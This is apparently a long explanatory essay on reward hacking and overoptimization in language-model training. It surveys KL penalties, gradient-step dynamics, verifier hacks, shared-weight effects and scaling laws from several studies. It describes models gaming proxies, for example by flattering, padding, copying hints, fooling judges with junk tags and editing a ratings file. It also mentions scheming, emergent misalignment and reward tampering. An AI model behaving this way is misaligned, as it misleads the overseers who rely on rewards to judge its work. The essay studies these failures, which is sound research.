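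Always doing something that has a base probability of one in 22,000 adds 10 nats of KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so they infer that the agent had moved further from human behavior than from Mixtral. They did not measure this in the training data. They also acknowledge that the experiment leaves part of the theory untested, because the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its being optimal. But the experiment does support the claim that optimization can turn a pretrained model toward a simple, unhuman habit with a modest, one-time increase in KL divergence. Lengthening the conversation under the same total KL limit did not make silence less frequent, and in the 20-nat runs it made silence more frequent. They therefore advise developers to track total KL divergence, since the same total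 gives a smaller per-token average in a longer conversation.

Cohen and colleagues don't blame KL divergence itself. If developers instead limited total variation distance, the largest change in any event's probability, only reward-maximizing actions would become more likely, even if the base policy copied the trusted person perfectly. They propose a different imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns it. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. If the true description of the person is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. They could not test this imitator because nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

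### A guaranteed gain by the wrong route

Even if the base policy is trustworthy, the errors are well behaved and a theorem guarantees that the true goal has improved, the proxy may still have risen off-path. In the earlier example of a reward for length, length had a correlation of 0.41 with care but no effect on quality. If the developer keeps only the long answers, the χ² divergence is 1.5 and the share of careful answers rises by 25 percentage points, of which Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees at least 13.

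The theorem's guarantee holds for this policy but not for one that pads every short answer, which earns the same proxy reward but has a χ² divergence of 2.3. The bound can therefore separate a change that helps from one that doesn't. But even in the change it certifies, the reward comes from length alone. The calculation would be the same if length really did make answers better, because its only inputs are probabilities and rewards. The square-root bound and the quantilizer's limit on cost also use no information about what causes what.

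## Small gradient steps from a pretrained model

A KL penalty is only one of the restraints the reply from closeness relies on. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), RLVR training often uses little or no KL penalty. Without one, the best policy is whatever scores highest, however far it is from the base policy. Defenders of closeness can still argue that training won't get that far, because gradient descent makes small changes to a model that already behaves well and will find some improvement near its starting point. This argument is about the path training takes, so it needs different evidence from the argument about the KL penalty.

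### How small steps add up

The size of a gradient step is most directly the distance between the old weights and the new ones, which is a poor guide to how much behavior changes. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output the same. A slight change to other weights in the same network may alter many outputs.

PPO limits changes in behavior instead. After sampling a batch of responses, it compares each token's new probability with its probability at the time of sampling. Once the ratio has moved by a set amount in the rewarded direction, usually 20%, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. This is a soft version of a trust region, the area around the current policy where the estimate of improvement is treated as reliable. An older algorithm, trust region policy optimization, sets a hard limit on the average KL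 divergence of each update. Both algorithms measure change from the policy that produced the latest batch, and that policy changes during training, so limiting each update doesn't limit the total KL divergence from the base policy.

Suppose the chatbot flatters 10% of users, and each update adds 0.1 to the log-odds of flattery. If we treat whole responses as single actions, no probability changes by more than about 10% of its value in one update, and no update moves the policy by more than 0.0013 nats. After 44 updates, the chatbot flatters 90% of users and is 1.76 nats from the base policy. The divergences of the 44 updates add up to only 0.04 nats.

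The sum of the separate divergences is so much smaller than the total divergence because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. Ten equal steps in the same direction produce roughly a hundred times the divergence of one. If a developer halves the step size and doubles the number of steps, the sum falls by half, but the chatbot ends up flattering just as many users. Small steps therefore keep a policy close only if there are few of them or they tend to cancel out, and they don't cancel out when the reward model consistently scores flattery higher.

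### Bad networks close to good ones

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Belrose and Pope, offers some evidence that local search finds good solutions even when bad ones are nearby. It describes experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an extra term that rewarded poor performance on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. They were usually close, in weight space, to the networks that ordinary training finds. In one example, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a sample of the data, passed among bad networks with test accuracy below 53% (guessing would give 50%) and reached 98.5%.

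This is good evidence that training doesn't draw evenly from the solutions that fit the training data, because it avoided bad ones that were available and nearby. It also shows that closeness in the weights doesn't guarantee similar behavior, since two neighboring networks can agree on the training data and differ completely on everything else. Gradient descent also found the bad networks once the objective included a term that rewarded bad performance. Nothing in ordinary training favored them, because they fit the training data no better than the good ones. A reward model that overrates flattery does favor a bad solution, so RL on a flawed proxy resembles the runs with the added term in this respect.

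Carlsmith's report on scheming describes an argument that local search could favor schemers. Suppose a model comes to understand its training while its goals still fall short of earning the highest reward. Gradient descent may then shift those goals to the nearest ones that do earn it. Schemers' goals are so varied that one of them may be nearer than the goal the developers intended. This is still a counting argument, but it counts only the goals near the model's current ones. It also depends on the distance between goals, which nobody knows how to measure.

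Exploiting a proxy can take a smaller change to the pretrained policy than getting better at the true goal. A chatbot that already flatters one user in ten can raise its ratings by flattering more often, but it would need a new ability to raise them by correctly answering a question that is beyond it. Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the reading experiment is consistent with this. However, gradient descent moves in whatever direction raises the reward fastest, which may not lead to the nearest high-reward policy. The outcome therefore depends on whether that direction also serves the true goal.

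### The angle between the proxy and the true goal

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question with geometry. They represent each policy as a point, its occupancy measure. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward rises fastest. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, because a policy can't take an action a negative number of times. They compare a proxy with a true reward by measuring the angle between the two directions, counting only movements that some change of policy could produce.

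We can picture policies as points on a map, where the proxy rises fastest due east and the true goal rises fastest 60 degrees north of east. If no constraint blocks it, an optimizer moves due east. Each unit of distance raises the proxy by 1 and the true goal by 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees. The true goal always rises at first if the angle is below 90 degrees and the starting point is not on the boundary of a constraint.

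Then the optimizer reaches a wall that runs from northwest to southeast. It can no longer go east, so it slides southeast along the wall, the direction that still raises the proxy. Each unit of movement now raises the proxy by 0.71 and lowers the true goal by 0.26. If the angle between the two rewards had been 30 degrees instead of 60, each unit would have raised the true goal by 0.26.

The map also illustrates their stopping rule. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true goal is at most θ. A step could lower the true goal only if its direction could be more than 90 degrees from the true goal. This is possible when the proxy gain per unit of distance is less than sin θ times the length of the projected proxy reward vector, and the rule is to stop at the first such step. With a bound of 60 degrees, the threshold on the map is 0.87, so the optimizer stops at the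 wall, where the gain drops to 0.71. With a bound of 30 degrees, the threshold is 0.5, so the optimizer can safely continue.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, including grids, random mazes of states and branching trees. They started from a random policy and increased the pressure to optimize the proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell from its peak. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the allowed angle might fall. If the developer underestimates the angle, the rule may give no protection.

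Applying this to language models raises two difficulties. First, a pretrained model has already learned to avoid nonsense, so it gives many responses a probability close to zero. This puts the policy very near several walls on the map, and the favorable first stretch may be short. Second, the angle gives all responses equal weight. For a single choice among responses, its cosine equals the correlation between the two rewards under a uniform distribution. If we treat the four kinds of response in the earlier example as four actions, that correlation is −0.97, which corresponds to an angle of 165 degrees. Under the base policy, the correlation is +0.76. The difference comes from the exploit, which has a probability of one in four under the uniform distribution but only one in 10,000 under the base policy.

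### What it means for a proxy to be hackable

The map also shows why some definitions make nearly every proxy hackable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because a policy can score higher only by cleaning at least one more counted room, which is worth at least as much to the owner as the kitchen. A proxy that counted only the attic would be hackable, since it would rank cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

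The safe case requires policies to be deterministic. If one policy cleans the attic half the time and another always cleans the kitchen, the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom scores them 0.5 and 0, while the owner scores them 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the opposite order from the owner. A language model's policy consists of probabilities, so it resembles this case rather than the safe one.

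Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, an unhackable proxy must either rate all policies in the set equally or rank them exactly as the true reward does. An open set is a region where any policy can be changed slightly in every possible direction without leaving the region. The result holds however small the region is. On the map, even a short walk southeast raises the proxy and lowers the true goal, though by less than a long one. The policies within 0.01 nats of a pretrained model contain an open set, so staying close to the model doesn't make an imperfect proxy unhackable, no matter how close. Considering only policies that score almost as well as possible doesn't help either, because those policies also contain an open set.

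However, the theorem proves only that a harmful step exists. It assumes nothing about the path an optimizer takes, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking." At an angle of 60 degrees, a third of all small steps that raise the proxy would lower the true goal if their directions were drawn evenly. Steepest ascent instead goes due east, where the true goal rises. Inferring from hackability alone that training will probably hack the proxy relies on the same assumption that undermined the original counting argument. When true value lies in a known range, the square-root bound also limits how much harm a policy very close to its base can do.

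Laidlaw and colleagues object that the definition is too restrictive, since only a rescaled copy of the true reward would satisfy it. Their alternative compares the optimized policy with the base policy, so it depends on the result of optimization. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this weaker standard and proves that, under its assumptions, the repaired reward functions meet it. Skalse and colleagues themselves suggest that future work should weight each pair of policies by how likely an optimizer is to encounter it.

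### Training favors responses that are already common

For language models, that likelihood depends heavily on sampling. Suppose the policy has a separate logit for each response, an adjustable number that a function called softmax converts into a probability. Gradient ascent on expected reward changes each logit at the rate

π(y) · ( r(y) − E[r] )

The factor π(y) appears because policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO can reinforce a response only when the model samples it. At the start of the four-type example, the expected reward is about 0.10, and the logit rises at a rate of 0.072 for better answers, 0.022 for padding, and 0.0008 for the exploit. The logit for better answers therefore rises about 90 times as fast as the exploit's, even though the exploit's reward is eight times as high. But when a developer gradually weakens a KL penalty, this factor is absent, and the exploit's log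 probability rises fastest from the beginning.

With exact gradients and unlimited time, training would still end at the exploit, but real training works from a limited number of samples. If each batch has 512 responses, a one-in-10,000 exploit appears in about 5% of batches, or about 51 times in 1,000 batches if its probability doesn't change. Over the same 1,000 batches, a one-in-a-trillion behavior has about one chance in two million of appearing, so training can't reinforce it directly. This is perhaps the best argument that a pretrained starting point protects against truly exotic behavior.

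The protection weakens if training makes related behavior more common. A chatbot that has learned to run commands on a server is more likely to edit the ratings file than the base policy was. Some algorithms also give rare successes more weight. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and often divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight pass-or-fail responses, a lone success gets a weight of about 2.6, while each of four successes gets a weight of 1.

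Sampling also matters when two responses earn the same reward. If both pass a verifier and receive a reward of 1, Li and colleagues show that their relative probability changes as follows:

d/dt ln(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂) · (1 − E[r])

The more common response pulls further ahead, until nearly every response passes. The KL-penalized optimum would leave the ratio between them unchanged.

### When hacks gain on correct answers

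A verifier can accept both correct answers and hacks, so small steps may help or hurt, depending on which of them gains more. Moya and colleagues derive the condition exactly for continuous gradient ascent on a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer. Let p_G be the probability of a correct response and p_H the probability of a hack. Their sum, p, is the acceptance rate, and q = p_H/p is the hacked share. For each group of responses, let s be the gradient of its log probability, which points in the direction in weight space that makes the group more common fastest. Writing N for rejected responses, the equation is

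d/dt ln(p_H/p_G) = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² ]

The last term in the brackets, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. It arises because hacks earn reward and so contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when a change in the weights that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct responses. The hacked share grows when the sum of the two terms is positive.

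Suppose the model has one response of each type, each with its own logit, and gives the correct one with probability 0.20, the hack with 0.05 and the rejected one with 0.75. Because the logits are separate, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q. Here q is 0.2, so the bracket is −0.6. Multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.1875 gives −0.1125, so the log-odds of a hack relative to a correct answer fall at a rate of 0.1125. The bracket is positive only if q exceeds one half, so hacks gain on correct answers only if they already make up most of the accepted responses.

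The hack still becomes more common at first, because both accepted responses take probability from the rejected one. It rises to about 7% of responses and then declines. The table compares the result with the KL-penalized optimum that has the same acceptance rate.

| | Start | Gradient ascent, 99% accepted | KL-penalized optimum, 99% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 97.1% | 79.2% |
| Hack | 5% | 1.9% | 19.8% |
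| Rejected | 75% | 1% | 1% |

Here the small steps do much better than the penalty, because they increase the share of whichever kind of response is in the majority among the accepted ones, while the penalty preserves the original proportions. If the model had started with 5% correct answers and 20% hacks, the same steps would have produced 97.1% hacks.

The result also depends on how the probability is divided up. If the model spreads its 20% of correct answers evenly over 20 wordings, each wording has a probability of 0.01, and the hack is five times as common as any of them. The log-odds of the hack relative to correct answers then rise at a rate of 0.03. Dividing a group into varieties made no difference under the KL-penalized optimum, but it does with separate logits and ordinary gradient ascent, so a single repetitive hack can beat a larger but more varied group of good answers.

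Real language models don't have a separate logit for each response. Moya and colleagues also tested a small one, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct ending and an incorrect beginning, so copying it was a hack. They used supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier then accepted 99.4% of the responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With separate logits, an even split between correct responses and hacks would have stayed even, but in this model training shifted it almost entirely toward hacks.

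Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody could detect this from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. They therefore audited some accepted responses for correctness and adjusted the updates to make known hacks less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. When they audited a quarter of the accepted responses, 95.2% of the final responses were correct. The starting model and the verifier were unchanged, so the improvement came from the information about correctness.

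### Weights shared across prompts

Language models use the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding an answer to one question can make it more likely as an answer to others. Li and colleagues studied this effect in a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every response. The model had about 100,000 parameters. Each of the 64 prompts asked it to multiply two whole numbers from 2 to 9, and it answered with one of the 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right product and one designated wrong string.

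They varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of errors the verifier would accept fixed. The base model answered correctly 44% of the time, and on average 12.8% of the probability it gave to accepted answers was on wrong ones (the hacked share). When each wrong string was accepted for only one prompt, training lowered the average hacked share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. When the same wrong string was accepted for every prompt, the average hacked share after training was 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%.

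This happens because each prompt that accepts a string makes it more likely on the other prompts, while each prompt that rejects it makes it less likely. Acceptances have a larger effect when the model's overall pass rate is low, and rejections have a larger effect when it is high. In a simplified version of the analysis, a wrong string becomes more likely if the fraction of prompts that accept it exceeds the current pass rate. A string accepted by three quarters of the prompts would become more likely while the model passes half the time, and less likely once it passes 90% of the time. More precisely, Li and colleagues weight each prompt by how often the model gives the wrong string there and how strongly that prompt's gradient affects the others. The simplified version omits other effects of about the same size, so it indicates a tendency, not an exact threshold.

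To check that sharing one network across prompts caused the effect, they gave each prompt its own copy, with all copies starting from the same weights. The effect disappeared, and the copies reached 95.9% accuracy when the same wrong string worked on every prompt.

The experiment also directly tests small steps. The table shows how the hacked share differed from the base model's after Li and colleagues trained with Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. All runs had 400 steps.

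| Learning rate | Wrong string accepted on one prompt | Wrong string accepted on all prompts | Final acceptance rate in the all-prompt case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 points | −5.1 points | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | −10.2 points | +2.8 points | 100% |
| 0.003 | −9.8 points | +60.0 points | 100% |
| 0.01 | +21.0 points | +86.9 points | 100% |

Smaller steps clearly helped here. The verifier accepted almost everything in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to choose smaller steps. Since the number of steps was fixed, the runs with smaller steps may also have done better because they moved less in total. The 2.8-point average is uncertain, because ten runs ended with hacked shares from about 2% to 56%. Other algorithms gave clearer results. GRPO raised the hacked share by 66 points when the wrong string worked everywhere, and plain SGD ended with no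 correct answers.

A KL penalty removed some of the benefit of sharing. When each wrong string worked on only one prompt, training without the penalty lowered the hacked share by about 10 points from its level in the base model. Raising β from zero to 0.3 kept the share at that level and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Preserving the base model's mixture of accepted answers helps only if training would otherwise make that mixture worse.

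Li and colleagues also compared two ways to repair a verifier that accepted two wrong strings for each question, a universal one that worked on every question and one specific to that question. Removing either kind eliminated the same number of accepted errors. At a learning rate of 0.001, removing the universal string led to 98.7% accuracy and removing the specific ones led to 90.9%. At 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points. So even for a fixed starting model, the harm from a verifier's errors depends on whether the model can reuse the same error across questions, as well as on how many there are.

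These results come from a tiny model with planted errors, and Li and colleagues present their explanation of larger studies only as a hypothesis. A shared error in their setting is one identical string, while in a coding model it might be a general trick, such as editing the test file. Still, the experiment shows that the same kind of small local update can preserve the base model's habits, improve them, or make them worse, depending on the step size and on where the verifier's errors fall.

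### Narrow training with broad effects

Because weights are shared across situations, fine-tuning can also change behavior in situations that the training never covered. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone can't explain it.

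This was supervised training on bad examples, so the model didn't find an off-path way to raise a proxy. But reward hacking can have similar effects. Li and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that reward hacking learned in production training generalized into broader misalignment. Moya and colleagues cite Denison and colleagues (2024) as evidence that reward hacking can also generalize to tampering with the reward itself.

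The reply from closeness faces a difficulty because developers normally compute a KL penalty on the prompts they use for training. If those prompts are all about coding, the penalty directly limits changes in how the model writes code, but not in how it answers requests for medical advice.

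## Measured overoptimization as the policy moves from its base

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues found that as a policy moves away from its base, its proxy score keeps rising, while its score on a stand-in for the true goal rises at first and then falls. They call this overoptimization. The early rise supports the reply that staying close to the base answers the counting argument, but the later fall limits that reply, so a developer has to decide how close to keep the policy.

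### A reward model in place of people

Finding the peak requires judging the policy's answers at many distances from its base, which would take a very large number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They treated the reward model's score, called the gold reward, as the true goal.

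In most of the experiments, the base policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the answer the gold model scored higher counted as the better one. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n and recorded the proxy and gold scores. They shifted both scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores so that one unit is one standard deviation.

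One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The first sample was a ramble about mussels with a gold reward of −0.52. The best of ten samples, as scored by a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold reward was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold reward of 0.55.

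Results on single questions are noisy like this, and only averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, even though the answer to the riddle is a sponge. The gold reward is therefore a proxy for human judgment too.

### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward R:

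best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, with different values for the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger β makes the decline start sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they don't expect it to hold very near the base policy.

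The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α/(2β), KL = α²/(4β²), R = α²/(4β)

For RL, the slope is α − β − β · ln d, so

d = exp(α/β − 1), KL = exp(2α/β − 2), R = β · exp(α/β − 1)

Suppose α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for RL. These values are invented, but they give curves of the right general shape.

| KL from base (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
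|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 20 | | 0.90 (peak) |
| 100 | | 0.39 |

Best-of-n peaks at about 148 samples. At 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples, the selected answers are no better than the base policy's. The first nat provides 75% of the best possible gain for best-of-n and 56% for RL.

The formulas also imply that stopping well before the peak sacrifices little of the gain, whatever the coefficients. At half the peak's KL divergence, the policy has 91% of the maximum gain under best-of-n and 95% under RL. At a quarter, it has 75% and 85%. This is probably the best quantitative argument for staying close, because a developer can set the limit far too low and still get most of the benefit. Setting the limit four times too high removes the entire gain under best-of-n and about 39% of it under RL.

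The developer still needs to know roughly where the peak is, which depends on the proxy. For RL, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. A developer who chose a limit of 106 nats because it was best for the better proxy, then kept it for the worse one, would get a gold reward of 0.34 instead of 0.90. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

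### What the gold reward can't distinguish

As in the earlier examples of length, a rise in gold reward doesn't show the causal path behind it, and neither does a fall, since padding, invented facts and irrelevant answers could all lower the reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They attribute part of the proxy's excess over the gold reward to regressional Goodhart. This is a reasonable interpretation of the fitted constants, but no experiment in the paper isolates the causes.

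The synthetic setup also leaves out any error that the gold model shares with human raters. If the gold model scores flattery too highly, flattery counts as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their work and mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. They say that their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for policies that can.

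### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their RL runs, so the rise and fall describe what happens as an unpenalized policy moves away from its base. They don't by themselves show whether a penalty helps. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in separate runs, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each.

In those runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its base. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the base, but its gold reward there was the same as that of an unpenalized policy at the same distance, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which fits the reweighting formula, since the penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy that close to the base. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable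 gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two widened.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. They mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's limit on each update also makes the distance from the base policy grow more slowly. They observed less overoptimization with this limit than with the explicit penalty, and said they did not know why.

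A defender of closeness can accept the early-stopping result, because early stopping keeps the policy close and the curves show that it works. But the result undermines the stronger claim that the penalty leads to better policies than the ones unpenalized training passes through anyway. If the penalty only determines where training stops, the developer has to measure the true goal to find the right stopping point, because the proxy reward is still rising when performance on the true goal peaks.

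### Why KL can't compare optimization methods

In the table of invented values, best-of-n is well past its peak at 10 nats, while RL is still improving. Gao and colleagues observed the same contrast in their data. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward, and it moved much further from the base policy before the gold reward fell.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives two reasons why KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a policy has been optimized. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as by switching between equally good phrasings, which increases the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward score. A very small change can also have a large effect on behavior if it is well targeted. Divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples in best-of-n, while in RL without a KL penalty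 it grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps.

The methods look more alike when the curves are plotted against the proxy reward. RL started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold rewards but reached a higher gold peak. Depending on the training method, the same divergence can mean that optimization has barely begun or that it has already gone too far. Knowing that a chatbot stayed within 10 nats of its base policy is therefore of little use without knowing how it was trained.

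### Overoptimization with the KL term in the loss

In many training setups, developers don't train a separate reward model. They use direct alignment methods, which adjust the policy using human comparisons alone. The best-known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from the reweighting formula. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln [ π(y)/π₀(y) ] + β · ln Z

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two responses. The policy's own probabilities thus imply a reward for each response, and DPO adjusts them until the implied rewards predict which responses people preferred. This builds the KL penalty into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

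Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this prevents overoptimization. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues (2020). They tried seven values of β each for DPO, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

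For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse as they moved further from the base policy. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and began to overoptimize almost immediately. Gao and colleagues' RL formula fit the win rates well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula.

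The loss doesn't reliably keep the policy close to its base, so these results don't show that staying close fails. The loss depends only on the responses that appear in the comparisons. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the base policy gives A and B equal probability, then any policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes the loss, including one that gives 5% to each and 90% to C, which appears in no comparison. Rafailov and colleagues show that a direct alignment loss can have infinitely many such solutions.

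IPO was designed to enforce the KL constraint better, and it generally kept the policy closer to its base for the same β. It was also less prone to overoptimization, with little or none in the largest model. This supports the reply from closeness, provided that closeness is measured by how far the policy moved and not just by whether the loss contains a KL term.

Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length was a better predictor of the change in its probability in smaller models and in models with tighter KL budgets. They suggest that models with little capacity or a tight KL budget rely more on simple features. In the four-type example, padding likewise supplied a larger share of the proxy gain as the penalty grew stronger. The length finding is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that a small change in the policy is mostly a change in substance. Adding a length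 correction to the loss changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not stop overoptimization.

### Penalizing steepness instead of distance

More recent experiments suggest that a KL penalty can do more than early stopping does, but that other restraints work better. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize the size of the gradient of expected proxy reward, or how steeply that reward changes with the policy's weights. This favors policies on a broad plateau of reward over those on a narrow peak.

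The reasoning is that true quality should change gradually between similar responses. If the proxy reward jumps sharply between two responses that mean nearly the same thing, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a narrow spike in proxy reward is therefore probably exploiting an error. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which doesn't describe text, so the case for language models rests on experiments. The method computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the update.

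Ackermann and colleagues compared this with a KL penalty on several tasks, using Qwen 2.5 models. In one task, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and later judged the trained policy's answers against reference answers. In another, the models solved school-level math problems. The reward came either from a small language model that graded the response given the correct answer, or from a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format.

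| | Win rate, reward model (3B) | Math accuracy, language-model judge (1.5B) | Math accuracy, fixed rule (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| RL, no restraint | 44.2% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| RL, KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| RL, gradient penalty | 59.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The results with the language-model judge strongly support staying close to the base policy. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without any restraint, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw unrestrained training in this setup produce answers full of extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which fooled the judge. When the reward came from a fixed rule, there was no comparable collapse for the KL penalty to prevent. The penalty left the larger model's accuracy about the same and lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's from 52.1% to 44.2%.

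The win rates also conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, yet the KL penalty still beat unrestrained RL by 8.6 points. The penalty apparently produced better policies here than unrestrained training reached at any point. The comparison isn't exact, because the models, the RL algorithm and the judge all differ from those of the earlier study. Ackermann and colleagues also searched for the best penalty strength at each model size. Still, the result supports Gao and colleagues' warning that their finding might depend on the settings.

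Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, the periodic replacement of the reference model that He and colleagues used for image generators. In theory, resets lead to the same optimum as a weaker penalty, but on the summarization task they did better than every fixed penalty tested. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. One of the other three models didn't benefit, and its win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient shrank late in each round, and that the reward model's error on the policy's current answers shrank with it. If they are right about the cause, the quality of the final policy depends on the policies training passes through, as well as on the optimum that the reward and the penalty define.

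Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient penalty could favor a plateau where the proxy is wrong, though they didn't see this happen. Padding may be an example. An extra filler sentence probably raises the score only a little, so a policy that pads its answers need not be at a sharp peak in the proxy. The method seems better suited to preventing abrupt exploits, like the extra brackets, than gradual habits the base policy already has.

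### How much distance the data can support

As expected, Gao and colleagues found that a reward model trained on more comparisons can generally be optimized further safely, but they found no simple formula for this relationship. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped considerably, while training four times on the same ones didn't help.

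Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula. In their model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Then

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

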